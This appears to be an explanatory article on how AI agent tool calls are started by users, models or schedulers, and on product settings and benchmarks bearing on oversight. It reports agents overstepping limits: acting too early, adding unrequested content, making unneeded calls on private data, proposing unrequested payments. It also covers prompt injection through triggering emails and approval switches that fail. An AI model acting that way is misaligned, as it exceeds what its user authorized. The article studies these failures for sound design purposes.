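# Who Starts an AI Agent's Tool Call: Users, Models and Schedulers, and What Each Means for Oversight

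## What it means to start a tool call

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to take actions such as opening a file, sending an email or paying a bill. A tool call is the model's request for such an action. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, and the software carries out the request. An AI agent is a model that does this repeatedly, reading the result of each call before choosing the next, until it stops.

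With a plain chatbot, there is little doubt about who started an exchange, because someone types a question and waits for the answer. With an agent, a user may type a command that names the action, the model may take a step nobody mentioned because it seems to serve the request, or a scheduler may start the agent at night while the user is asleep. These cases differ in who could have foreseen a mistake and who was there to stop it.

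### The agent loop

Agents from different companies run on much the same cycle. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, the cycle has five steps:

1. A message arrives. The software sends it to the model along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model responds with text, with one or more proposed tool calls, or with both.
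3. The software runs each proposed call, unless a rule or a person blocks it, and collects the results.
4. The results go back to the model, which responds again, and the cycle repeats.
5. When a response contains no tool calls, the loop ends and the person gets the final text.

In Anthropic's worked example, a person asks the model to fix the failing tests in a code file, and the model chooses every step. It requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads the code and the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the model reports that it has fixed the bug.

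Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before control returns to the user. (The two companies count differently. Anthropic calls each pass through the cycle a turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for the whole journey from message to final answer. A *run* here means one stretch of work from the moment something wakes the agent until it stops, however many calls it contains.)

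The model never executes anything itself. Anthropic tells developers that the model determines which tools to call and the developer controls whether those calls go ahead. Any check on a call must happen after the model proposes it and before the software executes it. If the call is refused, the run continues, and the software sends the model a rejection message in place of a result. The model typically then tries another approach or reports that it can't proceed, so someone who refuses one payment may soon see a second proposal.

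The results of earlier tool calls also shape later ones. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which covers the company's Copilot coding agent, describes a model that receives the full history at every pass, including all earlier calls and their results. If the agent opens an email in its second call, that email becomes part of the input for the third. In a long run, the original message is therefore only one influence on a late call, and it may not be the main one.

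### Three questions about one call

"Who started this call?" can mean what triggered the agent, who chose this particular call, or who approved it. These questions need separate answers, but people easily merge them because in the most familiar case, where someone types a command and watches it happen, the same person does all three.

What woke the agent has one answer for the whole run, but who chose the call can differ from one call to the next. Approval varies the most of the three. A person may answer an approval prompt, a message asking them to allow or refuse one proposed call before it runs. Or they may have given a standing permission, which is consent given once in advance for later calls they won't see beforehand. Other software may check the call, or there may be no check at all.

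The usual labels for kinds of start answer different questions from this list, which is where much of the confusion comes from:

- A *user-initiated call* is one that a person asked for by name or by an explicit command.
- A *model-initiated call* is one that the model chose to make, whether or not a person started the run.
- A *scheduler-initiated run* is one that software started with no new message from a person.

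The labels "user-initiated" and "model-initiated" apply to individual calls, while "scheduler-initiated" applies to a whole run, so they can overlap. If a scheduler starts an assistant at night and the assistant pays a bill that no instruction specified, the run is scheduler-initiated and the payment is model-initiated. It isn't useful to ask whether the scheduler or the model "really" started the payment.

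Scheduler-initiated runs are either timed or event-triggered. A *timed run* starts at a set hour or interval. An *event-triggered run* starts when something happens elsewhere, such as an email arriving or a colleague opening a bug report. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* covers both for Claude Code. A user can have the agent check every five minutes whether a new version of some software has gone live, or can have the system that builds and tests the software send news of a failure to the session. The two kinds of run can do nearly the same job, since an agent that checks an inbox every minute will handle the same messages at almost the same time as one that starts when each email arrives. But while the user sets the time of a timed run in advance, whoever causes the event determines when an event-triggered run starts and, unless the software sets a limit, how many runs there are.

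### Who controls what in the Model Context Protocol

The most widely shared vocabulary for tool calls comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the 28 July 2026 announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the protocol, a service such as a calendar or a database runs a *server* that offers capabilities, and the AI application contains a *client* that connects to it. The model selects a tool, the client sends the request to the server, and the server returns the result to the model through the client.

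Model Context Protocol's *Overview* assigns a different controller to each of the three kinds of thing a server can offer. Prompts are user-controlled templates that a person invokes, for instance by picking a menu option or typing a slash command. Resources are application-controlled material, such as file contents, that the application attaches for the model to draw on. Tools are model-controlled functions that act, for instance by writing a file or sending data to another service.

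A travel example in the Model Context Protocol guide to servers combines all three in one job. The user picks a template called "Plan a vacation" and fills in New York to Barcelona, a week in June and a budget of $3,000. The user also selects a calendar, a list of travel preferences and the record of an earlier trip, which the application loads. The model then searches for flights and hotels, checks the weather, books the trip, adds it to the calendar and sends a confirmation email. The template came from the travel company's server, but it can lead the model to call a tool on the separate weather server. "User-controlled" therefore describes only the decision to use the template, not the tool calls that follow.

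The hierarchy also doesn't account for agents started by a schedule. It covers who controls each building block and leaves starting the agent to the application. That is beginning to change for events. The Model Context Protocol working group on tasks and events was set up because clients could learn of a change on a server only by asking repeatedly or by holding a connection open. The protocol's list of proposals now gives an Events extension the status "Final". The protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes it as subscriptions to events in other systems. Like every extension, it is off until a developer turns it on.

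The current specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call but does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to deny calls. In the standards vocabulary that the protocol uses, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can reach, signal when a call happens and ask for confirmation. Every provision on this page about a person seeing or stopping a call is a SHOULD, and the page also lets developers offer tools through any interface they like. The latest Model Context Protocol draft keeps the wording.

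A draft of the Model Context Protocol front page contains a firmer-sounding sentence, which says that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the "must" is in lower case, and under the page's own rule such words have their special meaning only in capitals. The maintainers also say that the protocol itself cannot enforce principles like this one. An agent that works overnight with nobody to ask therefore departs from a recommendation but breaks no binding rule of the standard. The text does not specify whether permission given weeks earlier counts as "explicit user consent".

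One improvement in the July version is that a server can now respond to a call by requesting more input. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached, and the connection doesn't have to stay open in between. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, welcomed this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before the tool acts. It helps most when someone is available to answer.

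### One assistant, started four ways

Take an assistant with access to a small firm's inbox, its document folders and its bank account. Its job is to file invoices and pay them. The firm's owner could set it up in any of these ways:

| Version | What woke the agent? | Who chose the call? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner types a command to file the invoices | The owner's command | The owner, though the model picks the emails and folders | The owner, by giving the command |
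| The owner asks what is in the inbox, and the model decides to pay an invoice | The owner's question | The model | The owner, if an approval prompt appears; otherwise an earlier standing permission covers it, or nobody approved it |
| The assistant runs every night at 2 a.m. | A clock that the owner set | The model, working from a saved instruction | The owner, in advance, if a standing permission covers the call |
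| The assistant runs whenever an email arrives | An email, at a moment its sender picked | The model, working from a saved instruction and the email | The owner, in advance, if a standing permission covers the call |

Sorted by who chose the action, the unrequested payment belongs with the overnight runs. Sorting by what triggered the agent would instead group it with the typed command, since the owner was at the keyboard both times. But the payment, unlike the command, would alarm most owners, because they asked for information and the agent transferred money. The owner's presence helps only if the software pauses long enough for them to say no.

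Even a typed command usually leads the model to initiate other calls. To file the invoices, the assistant has to search the inbox, open attachments and decide that one document is an invoice and another is a quote, though the owner explicitly asked only for the filing. These model-initiated calls are usually harmless because they only read data.

In the version that runs when an email arrives, an outsider decides when the agent runs and writes the first text it reads. That creates an opening for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in content an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. The nightly version reads the same emails and is exposed to the same risk, but the sender can't choose when it runs.

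When no person is present, a call that would normally need approval, such as a payment at 2 a.m., could fail or go through depending on how the agent is run. In its default mode, Anthropic's developer kit refuses a call that no rule allows if the developer has supplied no way to ask for approval. Scheduled tasks in the company's cloud, however, go ahead without permission prompts, according to Anthropic.

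### Where the kinds run into each other

Some agents can schedule their own runs. In Claude Code, the model does this by calling a tool named CronCreate, as it would call any other tool. CronCreate takes a time, an instruction to run at that time, and a choice between running once and repeating. Suppose the invoice assistant finds a bill with no order number, writes to the supplier, and schedules itself to check for a reply at nine the next morning. The scheduler starts that run at nine, so the run is scheduler-initiated and timed, but the model chose the time and wrote the instruction it will follow. The owner may only have asked, the day before, for the invoices to be sorted out.

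A single command in Anthropic's Claude Code, */loop*, covers several such positions. The user can specify both a task and the interval between repetitions. If the user gives only a task, the model picks the wait before each repetition, from a minute to an hour, based on what it found the last time. If the user gives neither, the model still picks the wait, and the software supplies a built-in instruction to continue unfinished work, tend to the current code changes, and then look for bugs or things to tidy. Under that instruction, the agent may push or delete code only to continue something the conversation already authorized. The user can cancel a loop, and a recurring loop expires after seven days so that a forgotten one can't run forever.

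These settings differ in how much the user specified (the time, the task, the particular action) and how long ago. It is hard to say at which of them the user stops being the one who starts the work, so the kinds of start are better seen as regions on a spectrum than as separate categories. Suppose the owner of a nightly run wrote yesterday, "file everything from these two suppliers in this folder". That run is in some ways closer to a typed command than the surprise payment is, even though the owner was watching when the payment happened.

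Handing work to a second agent also makes it harder to tell who started a tool call. Anthropic's kit includes a tool that starts subagents, which are agents that take on part of a job. Suppose the invoice assistant reads the inbox and passes the message "pay invoice 1182" to a separate payments agent. That message starts the payments agent's loop and names the action as plainly as a command from the owner would, but a model wrote it. The payments agent is carrying out an explicit order, yet the payment is model-initiated when traced from the start of the chain, and the owner, a clock or a stranger's email may have set the chain off. The message also doesn't show whether the owner's permission for the first agent extends to the second.

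Anthropic counts a subagent's costs towards the budget of the whole chain, and when that budget runs out, the software stops any subagents still running in the background. What starts each agent is less clear. The Model Context Protocol working group notes that systems with a supervising agent and subagents depend on notices that a task is complete. Such a notice can itself be an event, so a subagent may restart the supervising agent by finishing its task.

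## Product settings that decide who may start a call

The owner in the invoice example might let the assistant decide when to file documents but want it to pay bills only on command. Some products have a setting that roughly makes this distinction. Others have settings that start the agent when no user is present.

### Skills reserved for the user or the model

In Claude Code, a skill is a set of saved instructions for a particular job, such as releasing a new version of a website. The model normally sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when the skill looks relevant. A user can also load a skill by typing its name after a slash, as in */deploy*.

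Two settings at the top of the skill's file change who can do this. The line *disable-model-invocation: true* stops the model from starting the skill, and *user-invocable: false* stops the user. Anthropic documents a purpose for each, and the two settings combine as follows:

| *disable-model-invocation* | *user-invocable* | Can the user start it? | Can the model start it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
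| false (default) | true (default) | Yes | Yes | Ordinary skills, such as summarizing recent changes |
| true | true | Yes | No | Jobs with side effects or where timing matters, such as deploying code or sending a Slack message |
| false | false | No | Yes | Background knowledge, such as how an old system works |
| true | false | No | No | None |

The user-only and model-only settings serve different purposes. The user-only setting guards against a bad decision by the model. In Anthropic's words, "You don't want Claude deciding to deploy because your code looks ready." The model-only setting mostly keeps the user's menu clear of skills that would accomplish nothing if a user called them, such as a file about an old system. Using both at once is probably a mistake. The agent-sh project, which publishes rules for checking agent configuration files, rates the combination as a high-severity error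 because neither the user nor the model can start the skill.

Developers may also reserve a skill for the user because running it takes time and tokens. Claude Code comes with a skill called */verify*, which launches the user's program and tests a change against it. Since version 2.1.215, the model can't start it unprompted. Anthropic says this lets users control when these long checks use time and tokens.

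A user can also leave the decision partly to the model. Anthropic explains in the October 2026 documentation that a slash followed by a skill's name runs the skill only at the start of a message. After other text, it only permits the model to run the skill. If a user writes "Fix the login page, then /deploy if the tests pass", the model therefore decides whether to run the deploy skill. By the same rule, "why did /deploy fail yesterday?" would permit a run, though the writer probably didn't intend that. Anthropic advises people to leave off the slash if they want to mention a skill without permitting a run.

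The meaning of "user-only" is harder to settle for scheduled commands. If a user schedules the message "/deploy" for midnight, the user wrote the command but isn't there when it arrives. Since version 2.1.196, Claude Code has not counted this as the user starting the skill, so the user-only setting blocks it. Anthropic notes that the message still reaches the model, but as plain text that doesn't run the skill. I think blocking it is safer, because tests that passed in the afternoon may be failing by midnight.

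Users can override a skill author's choices from their own settings, which is useful in a shared project when they don't want to edit a colleague's file. They can leave the skill on, show the model only its name, let only users start it, or turn it off. They can also write a rule that stops the model from using a particular skill, or any skill. The overrides don't affect skills that come in plugins, which users manage separately.

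### Calls that a developer forbids or forces

Developers who build applications on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can control tool calls with a setting called *tool_choice*, which they send with a request to the model. On the automatic setting, the model decides whether to call a tool. The developer can instead forbid tool calls, require the model to call some tool, or require it to call a particular one.

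Forbidding calls is useful when the developer wants the model to write a summary or a plan before it acts. Forcing a call is a common way to get information in a fixed format. The developer of the invoice assistant might define a tool called *record_invoice*, with fields for the supplier, the amount and the due date, and force the model to call it for every attachment. The developer has then chosen the action, and the model only fills in the fields.

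A model under this setting can't decline to call the tool. If the attachment is a lunch menu, the model still has to produce an invoice record, and it may well invent an amount. This does little harm if the tool only fills in a form for someone to look at, but the setting would be a bad choice for a payment tool. The developer's software can still refuse a forced call. The setting also has to change during a run, because an agent that must call a tool on every pass never finishes by itself.

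People who write skills can make similar choices in advance. LibreChat, an open-source chat application that works with models from many companies, has an *always-apply* setting that loads a skill on every turn without waiting for the model to request it. In Claude Code, a skill's author can embed commands that the software runs before the model sees the instructions. A skill that summarizes a proposed code change can fetch the change this way. If the model loads such a skill because it looks relevant, the embedded commands run even though neither the user nor the model chose them. These commands never trigger an approval prompt. In most modes, Claude Code abandons the skill if the user's permission rules don't already allow the command.

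### Agents that start with nobody present

Anthropic launched its main product for unattended work, called routines, in April 2026, and has since renamed them cloud scheduled tasks. A routine is a saved instruction together with the code repositories and connectors it needs. (A connector is a link that lets the agent use an outside service through someone's account.) It runs on Anthropic's servers, so the user's laptop can be closed. Anthropic lets users attach any mix of these triggers to a routine:

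- **A schedule.** The routine runs hourly, nightly, weekly or at some other interval, or once at a set time. The shortest interval is one hour, and the software rejects anything more frequent.
- **A web request.** Another program sends a message to an address that belongs to the routine, with a secret token to prove that it may. The message can include text, such as the details of an alert from a monitoring system.
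- **A GitHub event.** The routine runs when someone opens or updates a pull request (a proposed change to the code), or publishes a release. Filters can narrow this down, for instance to changes by a particular author.

The one-hour minimum applies only to schedules, so a busy repository could set off a routine many times in an hour. Each event starts a separate session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two runs that don't share a conversation. Anthropic limits this with hourly caps on GitHub events and a daily cap on runs. The software drops GitHub events over the hourly cap instead of saving them for later, so someone who relies on a routine to review every change could miss some on a busy day.

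Claude Code has two other ways to schedule work, which run on the user's own machine. They differ from routines in how often they can run and whether they can stop to ask:

| | Routine | Desktop scheduled task | */loop* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | A schedule, web request or GitHub event | A schedule, while the app is open and the computer is awake | A timer, while the session is running |
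| Shortest interval | One hour | One minute | One minute |
| Can it ask for approval? | No | Depends on the task's settings | Depends on the session's settings |
| How does the user stop it? | Pause the schedule, remove the trigger or delete the routine | Close the app, which stops it until the app reopens | Cancel the task, or press Esc if the model is choosing the waits |

The desktop version can't do anything while the computer is asleep, which is an accidental safeguard. Closing a terminal window stops a loop, but if the user later resumes the session, Claude Code restores any fixed-interval loop that hasn't expired. It doesn't restore loops in which the model chooses how long to wait between runs.

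A routine's owner can still open the session while it is running, watch it and continue the conversation. What the routine may do without asking depends on what the owner agreed to during setup. In the list of past runs, a green mark means only that the session started and ended without an infrastructure error. The task itself may have failed, and the owner has to read the transcript to find out.

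Stopping a routine can also take more than one step, because each trigger has its own control. The owner can pause the schedule with a switch, revoke the token that lets other programs start the routine, and remove the GitHub trigger. Deleting the routine removes all its triggers at once, but the record of its past sessions stays. In a company, an administrator can turn routines off for everyone.

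Anthropic also uses the word "routine" in Claude Tag, a beta product that puts Claude into a team's chat channels. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a person describes a standing job in the channel where it should run, such as following a pull request or posting a regular status update.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, distinguishes more explicitly between attended and unattended starts. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes a *topic trigger* as responding to phrases that a user types, and an *event trigger* as responding to something outside the conversation, such as a new file in a shared folder or a completed task in a planning app. Microsoft also counts runs started by a clock as event-triggered.

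When an event occurs, the trigger sends the agent a message describing the event and, if the author wishes, instructions for handling it. The agent can then choose only from actions its author defined beforehand. A trigger scheduled to run every ten minutes sends 144 of these messages a day, and the company pays for the usage.

If an agent in Copilot Studio lacks the login for an action, it sends a message asking the user for it. When the agent is running unattended, nobody replies and the session can't continue. Microsoft advises giving every action a working login in advance, and an agent's author can also instruct it not to ask users for one. Anthropic similarly lets a skill's author remove the tool that the model uses to ask the user questions, and suggests doing this for skills that loop in the background. Both products keep a run from stalling on a question by preventing the question.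 This is sensible when a password is missing, but when a payment is doubtful, it would be better for the run to stall.

An administrator can stop Copilot Studio agents from reacting to events by blocking event triggers across a whole environment. A new trigger does nothing until the author publishes the agent. After that, the agent reacts every time the event occurs, so Microsoft tells authors to test thoroughly before publishing.

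OpenClaw leaves more of the decision to the model. It is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Its *heartbeat* is a timer that wakes the agent every half hour by default, usually to go through a short checklist that the user keeps in a file. The user can change the interval, or set it to zero to turn the heartbeat off, but the agent decides each time it wakes whether anything needs doing. If nothing does, it gives a set reply that the software discards without showing the user. If something does, it can message the user, and any answer starts a new turn.

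The schedulers in the big consumer assistants were more limited at first. OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT in January 2025, and Google added scheduled actions to Gemini that June, each with a limit of ten active tasks per user. The user describes a job and a time, the assistant does the job whether or not the user is online, and the result arrives as a message the user can reply to. OpenAI's Codex app, which came out in February 2026, has *automations* that run a saved instruction on a schedule and put the results in a queue for review. In all three, the user can pause or delete a task, but the natural point for a person to step in is after the run. That works well for a morning news summary or a draft code change, which a person can still discard, but less well for an email, which has already been sent by then.

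### Hiding a tool, instructing the model and refusing the call

A setting meant to keep the model from starting a tool call can hide the tool from the model, tell the model not to use it, or refuse the call when the model makes one. These methods offer very different levels of protection, but product menus rarely make clear which one a switch uses.

Claude Code leaves a user-only skill's description out of what the model reads. If the model tries to start the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. Anthropic says to expect the model to suggest that the user type the skill's command, such as */deploy*, instead.

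The last instruction is there because the block covers only the skill. Anthropic's example of a deployment skill has the agent run the tests, build the application and push it to the live server. These are ordinary commands, and the model may be able to run them without the skill if it doesn't follow the instruction and no other rule blocks them. An owner who needs to be sure the agent never deploys by itself should therefore block the commands as well as the skill.

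Anthropic makes the same distinction in its advice to users whose agent stops following a skill. It recommends moving any rule that must hold every time into a *hook*, which is code that the software runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as just before the agent edits a file. The hook runs whether or not the model is still following the skill.

Hiding is the weakest of these on its own, since the model may still find the hidden item elsewhere. For example, in a 2026 post on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user called ofir-drift reported that the editor didn't apply *disable-model-invocation* to skills in the *.agents/skills/* folder, though it did in two other folders. A forum member replying for Cursor couldn't reproduce the problem, and neither could ofir-drift in an empty project.

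In the original project, ofir-drift then asked the model where it had seen the skill. The model answered that the skill's folder had appeared in a list of changed files at the start of the conversation, and that the skill wasn't in the official list of skills. Models aren't always reliable about where they got information, but the explanation is plausible because the model had labeled the skill "untracked", a term that comes from such lists of changed files. The supposed bug remains unconfirmed. Still, the model learned the name of a skill that the software was hiding from it, and hiding the skill wouldn't have stopped the model from opening its file.

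### How the switches fail

A setting can also have no effect, as LibreChat's developers found while adding skills to the application. In pull request 12745, the project's owner, danny-avila (2026), wrote that the software had accepted and validated *disable-model-invocation* and *user-invocable*, but that they "had zero runtime effect". Someone could have marked a skill as user-only without seeing an error, and the model could still have started it. The fix went into a development branch on 20 April 2026, so the ineffective settings may never have reached a released version.

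The review of that fix shows how hard it is to get such a switch right. The first version hid user-only skills from the model's list and rejected any attempt to start one. OpenAI's Codex, which danny-avila used as an automated reviewer, then pointed out that the model could still read a hidden skill's instructions with the file-reading tool if it guessed the name. danny-avila blocked that too, but the new block also stopped the model from opening files that a user-only skill depended on, even when a user had started the skill.

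The next version made an exception for skills that the user had chosen in the current turn. Codex found that two of the application's other entry points didn't pass this information along, so the exception didn't work there, and danny-avila also fixed that. The exception still didn't cover skills that the user had started earlier in the conversation, which danny-avila listed as a known limitation. All of these problems arose because the software had to track who had asked for the skill and carry that information to every place that needed it.

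A typing error can switch off a setting. Anthropic warns that Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognize and doesn't report an error. If a skill's author writes *disable-model-invocations*, with an extra "s", the model can still invoke the skill. If a formatting mistake makes the whole block of settings unreadable, Claude Code still loads the skill but applies none of its settings. Until version 2.1.218, Claude Code also recognized only "true" and "false", so an author who wrote "yes" may have had no protection. A validation command now finds settings that Claude Code can't read, but the author has to remember to run it.

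Anthropic's choice makes sense for most settings, since a skill with a misspelled description is still useful. But when a setting exists only to prevent something, refusing to load the skill would be safer, because the author would notice the mistake right away.

Cursor had a failure in the opposite direction. A user called Alon_Levy_Shavit reported in *Disable-model-invocation: true completely hides plugin-delivered skills* that the setting removed such skills from the user's menu as well as from the model's list, so nobody could start them. Cursor confirmed the bug and suggested removing the setting for the time being, which would restore the menu entry but also let the model start the skill by itself. The thread closed automatically 22 days after the last reply, with no mention of a fix.

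The same setting can also work differently in different products. According to a reply on Cursor's forum, Cursor only partially supports *user-invocable: false*, so users may be able to start a skill there that is reserved for the model in Claude Code. Neither setting is part of the open standard for skills that several companies' tools share. Claude Code accepts both as additions to the standard, but Anthropic's own upload system for skills rejects any file that contains them.

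That failure is visible because the upload stops with an error. But uploading is one of the main ways to make a personal skill available to a routine, and the quickest way past the error is to delete the line that caused it. A user who does that with a deployment skill removes the rule against the model starting it, then makes the skill available to an agent that runs unattended. Committing the skill to the project's repository avoids the problem, since routines can load it from there with its settings intact.

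## How often agents are wrong about when to act

When a product's settings let the model decide whether to make a tool call, the model has to judge whether the user would want it. The model will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong payment matters more than a wrong reminder. In 1999, Eric Horvitz worked out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* how sure a program should be before it acts without being asked, and researchers still apply his approach to language models.

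### How sure is sure enough

LookOut, a program by the Microsoft researcher Horvitz, predicted from an email the user had just opened whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the user seemed to want one, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. This allows four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the appointment or doesn't, and the program either acts or does nothing.

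Suppose the user wants the action with probability p. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and C the cost of acting when the user doesn't, both measured against doing nothing. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. The gain exceeds the loss only when p is above this threshold:

p* = C / (C + B)

An unwanted reminder from the invoice assistant wastes a few seconds of the owner's time, perhaps about as much as a useful reminder saves. With the loss C and the benefit B both set to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the assistant should send the reminder if the owner is more likely than not to want it. A payment to the wrong supplier could take days to recover, while paying a correct bill unprompted saves the owner only a few clicks. With C = 9 and B = 1, the threshold rises to 0.9. These values are invented, but the threshold should clearly be much higher for a payment than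 for a reminder.

An explicit request pushes p, the probability that the owner wants the action, towards 1. If the owner types "pay invoice 1182", the assistant can be nearly certain that the owner wants the payment, which is enough to meet even a high threshold for acting. The request is much weaker evidence that the owner wants any other call the model makes along the way, such as opening a folder of tax returns.

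LookOut could also ask the user. Suppose being asked counts as a loss of 0.1 for the user on the same scale, and the answer is always correct. For the payment, asking is better than either acting or doing nothing whenever p is between 0.1 and about 0.99, which covers almost every case where LookOut has real doubt. At 2 a.m. the question has to wait until morning, but for most bills the delay does little harm. If the product doesn't let LookOut ask, the 0.9 threshold applies again.

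Horvitz also recommended that an agent do less when it is unsure. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week and left the rest to the user. The invoice assistant could similarly prepare a payment and leave it for the owner to send.

All this depends on the model's probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the events it gives a 90% chance happen. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the rule to agents that offer help with coding, writing and daily life. In a test of the thresholds without the rest of the system, an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the cases where help was welcome, and 72% of its offers were right. With a threshold calculated from the costs, those figures fell to 39% and 60%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to uncalibrated probabilities. A developer who sets a threshold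 of 0.9 for payments gets little protection if the model gives nearly everything a probability of 0.95.

### Acting when nobody asked

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often current models correctly judge when to act, using 400 scenarios built around the email, calendar, chats, contacts and wallets of 50 invented people. In one, a calendar entry for a trip might lead an agent to check whether the person has the right supplies, and then whether anyone has authorized it to buy more. Each scenario has four to six events. At a chosen point, the agent sees what has happened so far, can search the person's files and databases, and then either takes one action or does nothing.

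Ten models produced 8,000 responses, and 20 expert annotators judged whether each was acceptable. They could accept a decision to do nothing if that was the right choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.88% of its responses judged acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.75%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did worst at 30.38%. These figures cover only the models' decisions, before an approval prompt or any other check could stop the call.

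The annotators rejected 3,575 responses. In 2,188 of them (61.20%, or about 27% of all responses), the agent had acted too early or gone too far. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late.

Much of the difference between models came from how often they held back. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of its responses, while the older Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in under 4%. In the 623 situations that both models faced, Pro's extra activity gained it about 6 percentage points in acceptable interventions but lost it about 21 points in acceptable restraint. But when Pei and colleagues compared two Qwen models in the same way, the more active one did better by 14 points.

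An agent can also choose the right moment and still do too much. In one scenario, the stored authorization allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. The annotator marked this as excessive, though most households would find it the more useful message. Annotators rejected some well-timed actions with outside effects, and 76% of those went too far. Well-timed reminders more often failed by offering too little help.

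Reading the user's records before acting seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of the reminders and other notices that models sent after reading the contents of those records, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared responses to the same situation and adjusted for differences between models. This supports letting an agent read more freely than it acts, although reading private records has its own drawbacks.

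The same annotator judged all ten models in a given scenario. This makes the ranking fairer, because a strict annotator is strict with every model, but it doesn't show how often a second annotator would have disagreed. When pairs of reviewers earlier audited the scenarios themselves, exactly one of the two approved in 165 of the 400 cases. They were answering a different question, but their disagreement suggests that reasonable people can differ a lot here. The scenarios also deliberately include moments when acting would be premature, so the 27% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would overstep in an ordinary week.

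Li, Pan and Wang (2026), in *ProEvent*, measured something closer to what an owner needs to know: how often an agent acts when there is nothing to do. Their agents read a user's incoming chat messages and kept the user's timetable up to date. The test used synthetic chats, with cancellations, changes of plan and irrelevant messages mixed in. The results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed greatly with its instructions:

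| | Changed the timetable when no change was due | Made no change when one was due |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.5% | 21.9% |
| The same model, encouraged to be proactive | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| The same model, told to reason first about whether to respond | 26.5% | 8.5% |
| People | 0% | 1.6% |

In their text, Li and colleagues give a higher false-action rate for the third row, 40.8%, but either figure is a large improvement. The agent also missed fewer changes, so the improvement didn't come from making it more reluctant to act. GPT-5.1 had the lowest false-action rate, at 24.0%, but it got the whole timetable right in only 26.7% of cases, compared with 90.5% for people. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

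Agents make the opposite mistake too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Proactivity-Gym, in which an agent works for a simulated user over seven to ten simulated days. Some users want to approve each change, while others have told the agent to go ahead with certain jobs. Across 23 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 5 did best on average, but it went exactly as far as the user wanted only 52.4% of the time.

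When the user had delegated a task, the agents failed to make a valid attempt at it in 77.21% of cases. Some of these failures may be due to inability, since the 23 combinations include very small models, but Claude Opus 5 still failed in 46% of cases. Oh and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' reasoning turned off, and turning reasoning up for one GPT model barely improved how well the model matched the user's wishes. An owner who has given an agent standing permission to do a job could therefore still find it undone.

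Oh and colleagues also had 30 people read agent logs and rate their trust in the agents on a five-point scale. The agent in the logs always got the task right but sometimes ignored the user's wishes about approval. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average after the agent went against those wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to following them. In Horvitz's terms, a wrong action does more harm than its immediate damage, because the user also becomes less willing to rely on the agent later.

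Only 27% of the same participants would accept correct work that competed with what they were doing, but 98% would accept work done while they were away, even if it needed correcting the next morning. This is a good argument for overnight runs, at least when the agent leaves something for the user to review. It may not apply to payments, which a user may not be able to correct the next morning.

### Unneeded calls after a request

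A user's request should remove most of the doubt about whether to act, but the agent still has to decide how much to do. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests to use private data. For example, "check my balance" requires one call, but a banking agent may also fetch recent transactions, savings details and card information.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 tasks in areas such as banking, health and travel, each in precise, moderately precise and vague versions. All three versions of a task required the same tools, so the researchers could compare the agent's calls with a fixed list. The seven models they tested kept almost exactly to the list when the wording was precise, but used about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when it was vague. All seven exceeded the list on average. DeepSeek-v3 exceeded it least, but it also left out the most required calls.

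The standard is strict, because it counts any call the user didn't literally ask for as excess. When people reviewed 340 of the extra calls, they judged 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and were neutral about the rest. For vague requests, they judged 64% unwanted. Some of the extra calls were good guesses about what the user would ask for next.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with the same threshold formula as Horvitz. If a model behaves as though missing a useful call is much worse than making a useless one, its threshold will be low, and it will call any tool that looks relevant. They present this as an interpretation and don't claim to have found such a calculation inside the models. It fits their results and would also explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 changed timetables so readily.

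When asked to justify each planned call, the models called slightly more tools. Telling them to remove calls they couldn't justify considerably reduced unnecessary calls, but also removed a few necessary ones. A model can produce a justification for almost any call, so it probably matters that the instruction makes leaving the call out a real option, as the third instruction in the timetable test did.

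Two other 2026 papers, both called *To Call or Not to Call*, concern whether models know when a tool is worth using. In the first, several models used a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, including problems where it was unnecessary and made the result worse. GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and also missed useful ones. The second is about the bias towards calling, and cites an earlier test in which models did much better when a call was necessary than when they should have made none.

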